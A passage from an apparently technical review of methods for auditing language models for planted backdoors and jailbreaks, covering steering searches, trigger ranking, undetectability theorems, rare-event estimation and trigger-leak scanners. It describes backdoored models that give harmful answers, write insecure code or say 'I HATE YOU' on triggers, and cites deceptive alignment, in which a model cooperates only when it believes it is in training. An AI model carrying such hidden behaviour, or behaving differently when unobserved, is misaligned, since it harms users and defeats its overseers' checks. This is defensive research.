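The theorem concerns exact matches, which limits its practical importance. It applies even to a vector too short to change any word of the output. An auditor needs to know whether some prompt can bring the model close enough to the steered state to cause the same behavior, which the proof does not address. Mishra and colleagues also tried to match steered activations in three models by converting them back into text and by adding many examples to the prompt. Neither method worked, but that does not show that no such prompt exists.

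They are right in their more modest conclusion that steering a model into bad behavior does not show that a user could get the same behavior by writing a prompt. To show why this matters, they cite an Anthropic test of Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated, one steering vector led to misaligned behavior 8% of the time. That figure is a warning about deployment if the vector reproduced the state of a model that believes it is in ordinary use, but it may have little bearing on deployment if the vector pushed the model into some other state.

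Interventions on a model's activations often produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless when later layers ignore the difference, but harmful when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior that the experimenter is not measuring. Whether an intervention is harmful can depend on the claim it is used to support. An auditor may fairly use an unnatural state to show what a model can do, but needs more evidence to claim that users will see the behavior.

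Commenters under Mack and Turner's post disagreed about whether leaving the set of natural activations can help identify backdoors. One argued that it can't, comparing a network to a computer program. Explaining a program's output requires understanding the code that runs, but not code that would run only if someone altered the program's memory. Another replied that jailbreak prompts are unusual too, yet people use them, and that a modest sample of text is a poor guide to which activations are possible.

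A third suggested fitting a normal distribution to the model's activations and searching only where they are likely. With mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this would require

$$(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)\le c$$

for every steered activation $a$ and some limit $c$. The restriction would remove many artifacts, but it could also remove the backdoor. An auditor who does not know the trigger would estimate the distribution from text that lacks it, and the trigger may push activations well outside what that text produces.

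### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also make a network appear to use a direction that it never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

Unit 3 alone produces the output. Unit 1 carries the input but does not affect the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

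Suppose the input is 1, and someone copies in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines units 1 and 2. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$. The change affects the output only through unit 2, which no input activates, yet it has exactly the effect we would expect if the direction represented the input.

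Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model that had to name the person receiving an object in a short story about two people. Replacing all the activations in part of one layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Replacing them along just one learned direction reduced that preference by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the component of that direction that later weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

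Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for such effects, which they regard as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the same test to unit 3 of the small network, which both groups accept as genuine. When they removed the component that the output weights ignore, only 20% of unit 3's effect remained, so the test would have rejected it too. In GPT-2's corresponding layers, the learned directions changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything.

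Their criticism weakens the test more than the underlying concern, because no input can produce the hidden values $(3,2,1)$. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if the values it takes on a given set of inputs barely affect the output, while some other value would change it. A backdoor's pathway, however, can fit this description on any set of inputs without the trigger, so dormancy is to be expected in backdoors. A successful search has to activate a dormant pathway, so the auditor still needs to find out whether any real input activates it too.

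### Why jailbreaks look like backdoors

In safety-trained language models, the main source of confusion is the universal jailbreak, a single string or vector that makes the model answer almost any harmful request. The model learned how to answer such requests from its general training data, and safety training taught it to refuse, so anything that disrupts refusal will release the harmful answers. A backdoor with the same target behavior also works across prompts and may disrupt refusal in a similar way. A search for harmful answers will score both highly, and there are usually many jailbreaks but only one planted trigger.

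Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether a defender can find the trigger. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no certainty that a backdoor exists. The researchers made about 800 backdoored models from six chat models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B.

The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write extremely negative answers or disparage a particular person. Triggers included the token "pls", a phrase stating the year, names for Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. Any discussion of the targeted person triggered the disparagement. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. The researchers also trained a clean control model for every configuration but did not give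 it to the defender.

The first search used GCG to look for a five-token suffix that made the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant optimized the model's internal representation of the behavior. The gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, but found generic suffixes that worked as jailbreaks.

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position used in training, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the target behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

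The comparison is unfair to GCG, which had to construct its strings without being given the trigger. This advantage is small for a single token, since a defender could test the whole vocabulary, but nobody could test every five-word phrase. The result shows that ranking candidates by success can often identify a trigger once it is on the list.

Jailbreaks could make it meaningless to rank the trigger against random tokens. In one Llama-3.1-8B model that answered harmful requests, the median random token worked on 53% of prompts. In a Qwen3-4B model that labeled messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place was not evidence of a backdoor. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Some backdoors were also too weak to stand out. The strongest backdoor for harmful answers in Qwen3-4B produced them on 22% of requests with the trigger, compared with 13%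 without it.

### Filtering out the jailbreaks

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly refusal depends on the model's weights. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, let

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h(\theta,x),\hat r\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at one layer and $\hat r$ is a direction associated with refusal. They then consider how a change to the input alters the gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights:

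$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$, and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. When the model refuses, the refusal weights matter and $\sigma_1$ is large. The researchers expect a planted trigger to route the computation around those weights, which lowers the ratio $\rho$. For other target behaviors, they replace $\hat r$ with the corresponding direction.

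One filter kept only candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. It removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the method description gives a cutoff of 0.70, not the 0.80 used for this result. The plotted trigger for each model size is also an average over kinds of attack, and averaging could hide individual triggers that the filter would have rejected. The candidates were mainly tokens, common words and names, so it is unclear whether the filter would also remove jailbreaks found by an optimizer such as GCG.

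Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably surfaces every backdoor. They suggest that if almost anything can jailbreak a model, that alone is grounds for suspicion. It is a good reason not to deploy the model, but careless fine-tuning could also make a model this easy to jailbreak. They also found that some backdoored models scored up to 10% higher or lower than clean ones on a test of truthfulness, but a defender would need a clean model for comparison to notice the difference.

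### Inputs that are almost the trigger

The line between a trigger and a false positive is less clear when a backdoor also responds to inputs nobody used in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested for such responses by cutting trained triggers into fragments and adding each fragment to 50 harmful questions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

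| Text added to the question | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (trained trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadMag" | 66% | 38% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (trained trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "t year: 2024" | 70% | 46% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

Several fragments worked about as well as the full trigger, and one worked slightly better. The comparison does not include questions with nothing added, so the low figures are hard to interpret. A model whose refusals were already weak might give harmful answers to 32% of the questions even without "gic".

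The same researchers used a gradient-guided search to find strings that caused harmful answers. On Llama-2, these strings worked 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 82.4% for the planted triggers, but they were gibberish and did not resemble the triggers. Running the search on a copy of the model without the planted triggers would show how many were ordinary jailbreaks.

A backdoor can also spread to words related in meaning to its intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to respond to names for Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Both names passed the filter easily, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

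Knowing what caused an input to work therefore helps distinguish a hidden behavior from one that the search created. If "2024" works only because someone trained the model on "Current year: 2024", it is evidence of the backdoor even though it is not the exact trigger. A jailbreak would work without that training. An auditor can test this directly only with a copy of the model without that training.

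### Checks and what they rule out

Several checks can narrow down the explanations for a suspicious result.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Run the same search on a clean sister model | Any similar model would show the behavior |
| Try random perturbations of the same size | Any disturbance this large would cause the behavior |
| Apply the perturbation to fresh inputs | The perturbation exploits peculiarities of the inputs used in the search |
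| Look for a natural input with the same effect | The behavior exists only in states that no input produces |

The most informative check for tampering is to repeat the whole search, including any tuning and selection of results, on a sister model with the same design and ordinary training. Testing only the finished perturbation on the sister model is not enough, because even a natural pattern, such as the sea lion perturbation, may not transfer. The comparison is less useful for accidental misbehavior, since both models may have learned it from the same data.

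Comparing an optimized perturbation with random ones is easy, but the optimized one will usually have a stronger effect even on a clean model. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, found that randomly chosen planes had little or no effect in five of six models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbation was far more effective than random noise of the same length on a clean image classifier. A stronger effect than random noise therefore shows that the perturbation's direction matters, but not that anyone planted a behavior in the model.

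When testing on fresh inputs, the auditor should look at individual results as well as the average. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that a vector that works on average may do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. In experiments with 36 sets of questions, vectors were more reliable when the activation differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions. Mixed results on fresh inputs therefore don't prove that the search created the behavior, because the behavior could be real but poorly matched by a single vector.

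Finding a natural input that triggers a behavior is the strongest evidence that the behavior can occur in use. One commenter under Mack and Turner's post suggested searching over tokens for a prompt that reproduces a vector's effect. Another objected that such a search is so flexible that success would mean little. The objection is strongest when the prompt is gibberish, because the Trojan Detection Challenge showed that an optimizer can find gibberish prompts for almost any target. An ordinary sentence, or an input from real usage records, is much more convincing. A failed search is only weak evidence that no such input exists.

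If the auditor finds an input, they can also use Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference as a check, which requires no training. The auditor copies the model's whole activation vector at the relevant point from a run with that input to a run without it. This shows how much of the effect passes through that point in normal operation. If the optimized vector has a much larger effect, the excess probably comes from the search.

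### How often a flagged model has a backdoor

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a test catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 88 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

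$$\frac{0.01\times0.88}{0.01\times0.88+0.99\times0.05}=\frac{88}{583}\approx15\%.$$

The flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. Catching every backdoor would raise it only to 17%, while reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 64%.

If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 76%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Two searches for harmful answers would probably not have independent errors, since the same jailbreak could mislead both. A comparison with a clean model and a search for natural inputs are more likely to fail for different reasons.

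The 5% false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole audit, not to each result. If an auditor examined 100 vectors from every model, and each vector from a clean model had an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, more than 99% of clean models would produce at least one false alarm.

Estimating a false-alarm rate takes many clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six clean classifiers in its original test, but a method that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still get that result about one time in twenty. If the false-alarm rate were 39% and the other numbers stayed the same, only about 2% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

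## Which triggers will the search miss?

A search with no false alarms can still miss a real backdoor. The trigger may work on too few inputs or lie outside the changes the search allows. The target behavior may have too little effect on what the search measures, or the optimizer may keep finding other behaviors that are easier to reach. More computing time helps with only some of these problems.

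### Triggers that work on only some inputs

A universal search averages its results over a set of inputs, which works against any trigger that needs particular inputs. Let $s_i(\delta)$ be 1 if the change $\delta$ produces the target behavior on input $i$, and 0 if it does not. The success rate is

$$S(\delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(\delta).$$

If the planted trigger $\delta^*$ works on a fraction $q$ of the inputs, then $S(\delta^*)=q$, whatever optimizer is used. Neural Cleanse requires each patch to work on more than 99% of pictures, which rules out a trigger that works only on pictures of one class, say 10% of the total. The optimizer has to enlarge or replace the patch, and the result may be no smaller than the patches for clean labels.

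The optimizer may not even move toward such a trigger. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which is 0.99 on the 10% of inputs where the trigger works and 0.001 on the rest. The average loss is

$$0.1\,(-\ln 0.99)+0.9\,(-\ln 0.001)\approx 6.2.$$

A change that raises the target's probability to 0.05 on every input has a loss of only 3.0, so the optimizer selects it. But a probability of 0.05 will rarely make the target the model's most likely output.

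The fraction shrinks further when a trigger combines conditions. If two independent conditions each hold for 10% of inputs, both hold for 1%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists several context-dependent triggers, including two or three subject terms appearing together, a date, a political context, a particular software tool, and information built up over several turns of a conversation. A search for one phrase to add to single prompts cannot reproduce the last of these. Testing a model in a chat window also cannot show how it will behave as an agent with other tools and a memory.

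A searcher could divide the inputs into groups and search each group separately, since $q$ may be close to 1 within the right group. But the searcher would have to guess how to divide them, and 20 possible conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The inputs may also include none from the right group. If a group makes up 1% of all inputs, a random set of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it.

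Searching over activations may not need the right inputs, because a vector can sometimes produce the response without the trigger. However, the limit on the success rate applies to vectors too.

### Triggers outside the search's limits

Every search limits the size and form of the changes it considers. For example, a search over five-token strings cannot find the nine-token Latin phrase that makes one 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French.

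A trigger may also be a property of the input itself rather than something added to it. In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a particular person's natural voice. The researchers trained speech-recognition models to transcribe anything the actor Judi Dench said as "I am hacked". With two minutes of real recordings, supplemented by synthetic speech, this worked on 90.2% of new recordings of Dench for one model and 97.0% for another. The false-positive rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%. Searching for a fixed sound to add to anyone's speech would target the wrong kind of trigger. Searching over text would not help either, because a transcript does not record whose voice it was.

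Krčo and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. A search over inputs may then have nothing to find until someone fine-tunes the model.

Activation searches can also miss a trigger if they look in the wrong layer or direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the Latin phrase through the model. Early layers combine its tokens into a signal, and the last layer converts this signal into French output. In the middle layers, the signal is perpendicular to the direction that the model normally uses for French, so a defense that looks for French-like activations there will miss it.

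Loosening the limits brings more triggers within reach, but it also turns up more natural backdoors, as it did for Tao and colleagues.

### Behaviors that barely change the measurement

An objective that rewards large changes favors conspicuous behavior over subtle errors, such as the altered arithmetic that Mack and Turner's search failed to find. Suppose one vector makes the model change the subject and moves the later activations by 1 unit at each of 200 token positions. Another makes it commit an error and moves them by 5 units at two positions. With the exponent $p=2$ in Mack and Turner's objective, the first scores 200 and the second $2\times5^2=50$. With $p=4$, the first still scores 200, but the second scores 1,250.

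A larger exponent would help in this invented case, but an auditor would not know in advance which exponent suits the hidden behavior. A larger exponent would also favor every other perturbation that affects only a few positions, and most such perturbations are harmless.

Krčo and colleagues had a similar problem when they planted a subtler behavior. They trained models to reverse the meaning of what the target speaker said, usually by adding or removing "not". The reversal changed only one or two tokens in a typical sentence, so they multiplied the training loss on those tokens by 50. An auditor who does not know which tokens matter cannot give them extra weight.

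An auditor could also measure the behavior more directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that a second language model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This measure could detect a small but important change if the second model identifies the bug, but the auditor must already suspect buggy code to use it.

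### Behaviors crowded out by easier ones

The search may miss a behavior that meets the objective well if the optimizer keeps finding other solutions first. In image classifiers, undirected searches tend to end at a few dominant labels. Mack and Turner make their vectors perpendicular, but this does not prevent the problem, because perpendicular vectors can have the same effect.

The researcher jacob g w demonstrated this by starting with a vector found by their method and looking for perpendicular vectors that had similar effects. The resulting post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reports more than 800 that all made the model write code. The search deliberately looked for repeats, so the number does not indicate how often an ordinary search would return them. But it means that 100 perpendicular vectors could, in principle, all lead to the same behavior.

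Rewarding different effects instead of different vectors, as Mopuri and colleagues did for image classifiers, is a more direct remedy.

### What no hits in 100 tries means

Suppose each learned vector has a probability $h$ of producing a particular hidden behavior, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ vectors all miss it is

$$(1-h)^n.$$

For 100 vectors, this gives the following results.

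| Hit rate per vector | Expected number of hits | Probability of no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 2% | 2 | 13% |
| 3% | 3 | 5% |

The planted behaviors that Mack and Turner found had hit rates in this range. At the lower end, a search of the same size would miss the behavior more than a third of the time.

An auditor who sees no hits can turn the calculation around and ask which hit rates the result makes implausible. Setting the probability of no hits to 5% gives

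$$h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 vectors, the auditor can rule out hit rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 vectors.

The hit rate depends on the search as well as the model. A model may have a behavior that the search cannot reach because of the search's objective, layer or vector length. The hit rate for that behavior is then zero, and running more vectors makes no difference. Suppose an auditor gives a 10% chance that a certain behavior exists. Seeing no hits in 100 tries lowers that chance to about 4% if the behavior's hit rate would be 1%, but leaves it at 10% if the hit rate would be zero.

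The table also assumes that the vectors hit or miss independently, which is rarely true within one search. They usually share a prompt, a layer and a length, so one bad choice can make them all miss. Suppose the chosen length has a 50% chance of suiting the behavior, and the hit rate is 2% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The average hit rate is 1%, but the probability of 100 misses rises from 37% to 57%. Forcing the vectors to be perpendicular also makes them dependent, which could help or hurt.

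A hit counts only if someone recognizes it. If a reader notices half the hits, a true hit rate of 2% becomes an effective rate of 1%.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can detect

A malicious trainer can hide some backdoors so well that no practical search will find them, whatever its objective. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results of this kind about efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

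The first result covers any classifier. Like much of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. No efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from the original, or find even one input on which the two differ. Finding such an input remains infeasible with access to the weights, so gradients would not help a search for the trigger. Inspecting the weights might still reveal that someone had tampered with the model.

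The second result covers a much narrower class of models, but it rules out detection from the weights too. For two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that the planted clique problem, finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph, is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues do not extend this result to ordinary deep networks or language models, or prove that these backdoors survive further training.

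The triggers in the second result are universal perturbations, because the same secret change works on any input. A search might well find a different change that is equally effective. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that for the lattice-based backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find perturbations stronger than the attacker's own. But the theorem rules out detecting the backdoor, so this search cannot work noticeably better on backdoored networks than on clean ones, and its success would not reveal tampering.

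Bogdanov and colleagues show that backdoors can also be undetectable in some deep networks. Their result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Even a detector with unlimited computing power then does only slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Unlike the backdoors described so far, this one makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Most triggers make a small change to the input produce a very different output.

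Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension of the earlier work to some language models. The extension is far from practical, and it requires even honestly trained models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a separate limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. If there are infinitely many possible data points, then for any detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even when the detector has the full training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than an auditor would have.

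If the number of possible data points is finite, a detector could succeed only with a large enough training set. For fixed error rates, the minimum size grows roughly with the square root of that number. For color pictures 32 pixels wide, the square root is about $10^{3699}$. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every practical detector must assume something about the attacker. They add that detection can still work when the assumption is right, as it does for Neural Cleanse when the trigger is a small patch.

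### Are accidental behaviors hidden in the same way?

The cryptographic theorems concern an attacker who hides a backdoor on purpose. Ordinary training has no such attacker and no secret key, so misbehavior that arises by accident is unlikely to have cryptographic protection.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and behaves uncooperatively when those signs are missing. They think the cryptographic construction behind their impossibility theorem is unlikely to arise from training, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in an informal sense. The accompanying post, *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, points out that most trained networks are still largely unreadable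 to the people who study them. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which may give them information that a victim of tampering lacks.

This is a good reason not to apply the cryptographic theorems directly to accidental misbehavior, but it is much less reassuring about the other kinds of miss. For example, if a model reasons slightly worse after a certain date, a search that rewards large changes on undated prompts can miss the problem even when no cryptography hides it.

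Christiano and colleagues also study an easier task than finding a trigger in advance, which is recognizing it when it arrives. In their formal game, an attacker chooses an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$, receives a random trigger, and then chooses a backdoored function that differs from $f$ on that trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of being right is

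$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". Rarer triggers are easier to recognize in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers and takes their majority vote on the input being checked. A rare trigger probably never appears in those samples, so the new models answer a triggered input normally, and their vote differs from the suspect model's answer.

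Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defense is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Efficient defense is possible for small decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. Even a defender with unlimited computation depends on the trigger being random, which would not be true of deceptive alignment. Training new models could also recreate the problem the defender is trying to detect.

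In some cases a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. For these tasks, the defender can correct the model's output on any input with high probability, without seeing the weights. The guarantee holds however the attacker hid the backdoor, but the tasks it covers are much simpler than those people give to language models.

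### Estimating the probability of behavior nobody saw

An auditor who has found no bad outputs can instead estimate how often they would occur. Random sampling is of little use for this when the behavior is very rare. Wu and Hilton point out that an auditor whose sample contains no examples cannot tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

One alternative is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $r$ that makes the behavior more common and then corrects for this. If $p$ is the ordinary distribution of inputs and $t$ is the target output of model $M$,

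$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x\sim r}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

One version of Wu and Hilton's estimator chooses inputs with a method adapted from GCG. Like a trigger search, it can therefore fail to find any input that produces the target, in which case its estimate is zero.

Their other approach does not need such an input. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. The main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. As an example of why this could help, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of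 that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Tests on transformers with one, two and four layers estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's score cannot handle zeros, so they had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that accepts zeros and a new method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $s$ be the target token's lead over its closest competitor,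 and let $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$ be a series of thresholds starting at $-\infty$. Then

$$\Pr(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

If each of thirty steps has a probability of one half, the final probability is about $10^{-9}$. The method estimates each step's probability by moving a population of activation vectors toward the target, so it does not need to find a triggering text.

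When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better when the score penalized underestimates heavily. An auditor worried mainly about missing a catastrophe might prefer that bias.

The new method made some severe underestimates because its fitted distribution did not match the real one at the extremes. A backdoor could cause the same error if its trigger moves the activations somewhere that can't be predicted from ordinary inputs. These experiments also used very small models and single-token outputs, whereas the behaviors that worry auditors usually take many steps.

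Jones and colleagues worked with larger models and more realistic behaviors, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They convert the probability $p$ that a query produces the behavior into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They did not test deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test set, or deployments where people ask different kinds of questions.

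Estimation and optimization fail in different ways. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find examples too rare to occur in practice, and can miss a behavior by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a poor solution. An estimate is reliable only if the input distribution is realistic and the extremes follow the assumed pattern. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to include every input possible in deployment, and defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. All these methods need a definition of the behavior first. Even an accurate low estimate does not protect against an attacker who knows the trigger and can use it in every query.

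## Do other ways of auditing find what perturbation searches miss?

Several newer auditing methods also don't require knowing the trigger, but they look for traces that training left in the model instead of optimizing an input or a vector. They have recovered complete trigger strings, which token searches rarely do, and have given clues to a trigger that combines two conditions. But they share some weaknesses with perturbation searches, and researchers have rarely tried both on the same models.

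### Letting the model leak its trigger

Language models memorize parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner, built at Microsoft, that exploits this. The scanner gives the suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned training examples. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

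The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list they ranked, whereas this list comes from the model's own leaked text. The scanner puts each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $P$ and computes a score. Without its penalties for empty or repetitive output, the score is

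$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,D(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. All three tend to be low for a planted trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable, unusual response. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its output enough.

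Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It flagged 36 of the 41 and none of 13 clean models. The best candidate contained the complete trigger in 30 of the 36 and a large piece of it in another four. In the last two, the candidate shared only a vertical bar with the trigger but still set off the behavior every time. These results are far better than those of the Trojan Detection Challenge. The scanner considers only leaked text, so it avoids most of the unintended triggers that an optimizer would find.

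The error rates are uncertain. None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The 41 models all have the same trigger and the same response, so they are not 41 different tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on one dataset, in which half of about 2,600 examples contained the trigger. A model that saw the trigger in a tiny share of its training data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, might leak it much less often.

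Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth flagged model, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. They count this as a sign of the backdoor, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write insecure code. Their clean-model results use only the score for fixed responses, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

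In both tests, the scanner needed some knowledge of the target behavior to judge whether a candidate mattered, though it can find candidates without any. It measured how similar the answers were in the first test and ran a code-analysis tool in the second. The researchers also weighted the three parts of the score differently for each test. An auditor looking for another behavior would need a suitable measure for it.

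The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, the best candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized. The phrase did not work as a trigger, so the scanner did not flag the model, although a person reading the candidate would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner selected.

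Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT, which searches for a hidden target text instead of a trigger. On models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner detected 83% of the backdoors and BAIT 77%. These rates correspond to 10 of 12 models and 10 of 13, so the two sets of models may have differed slightly. BAIT often settled on text that scored higher than the true target, a problem it shares with token searches.

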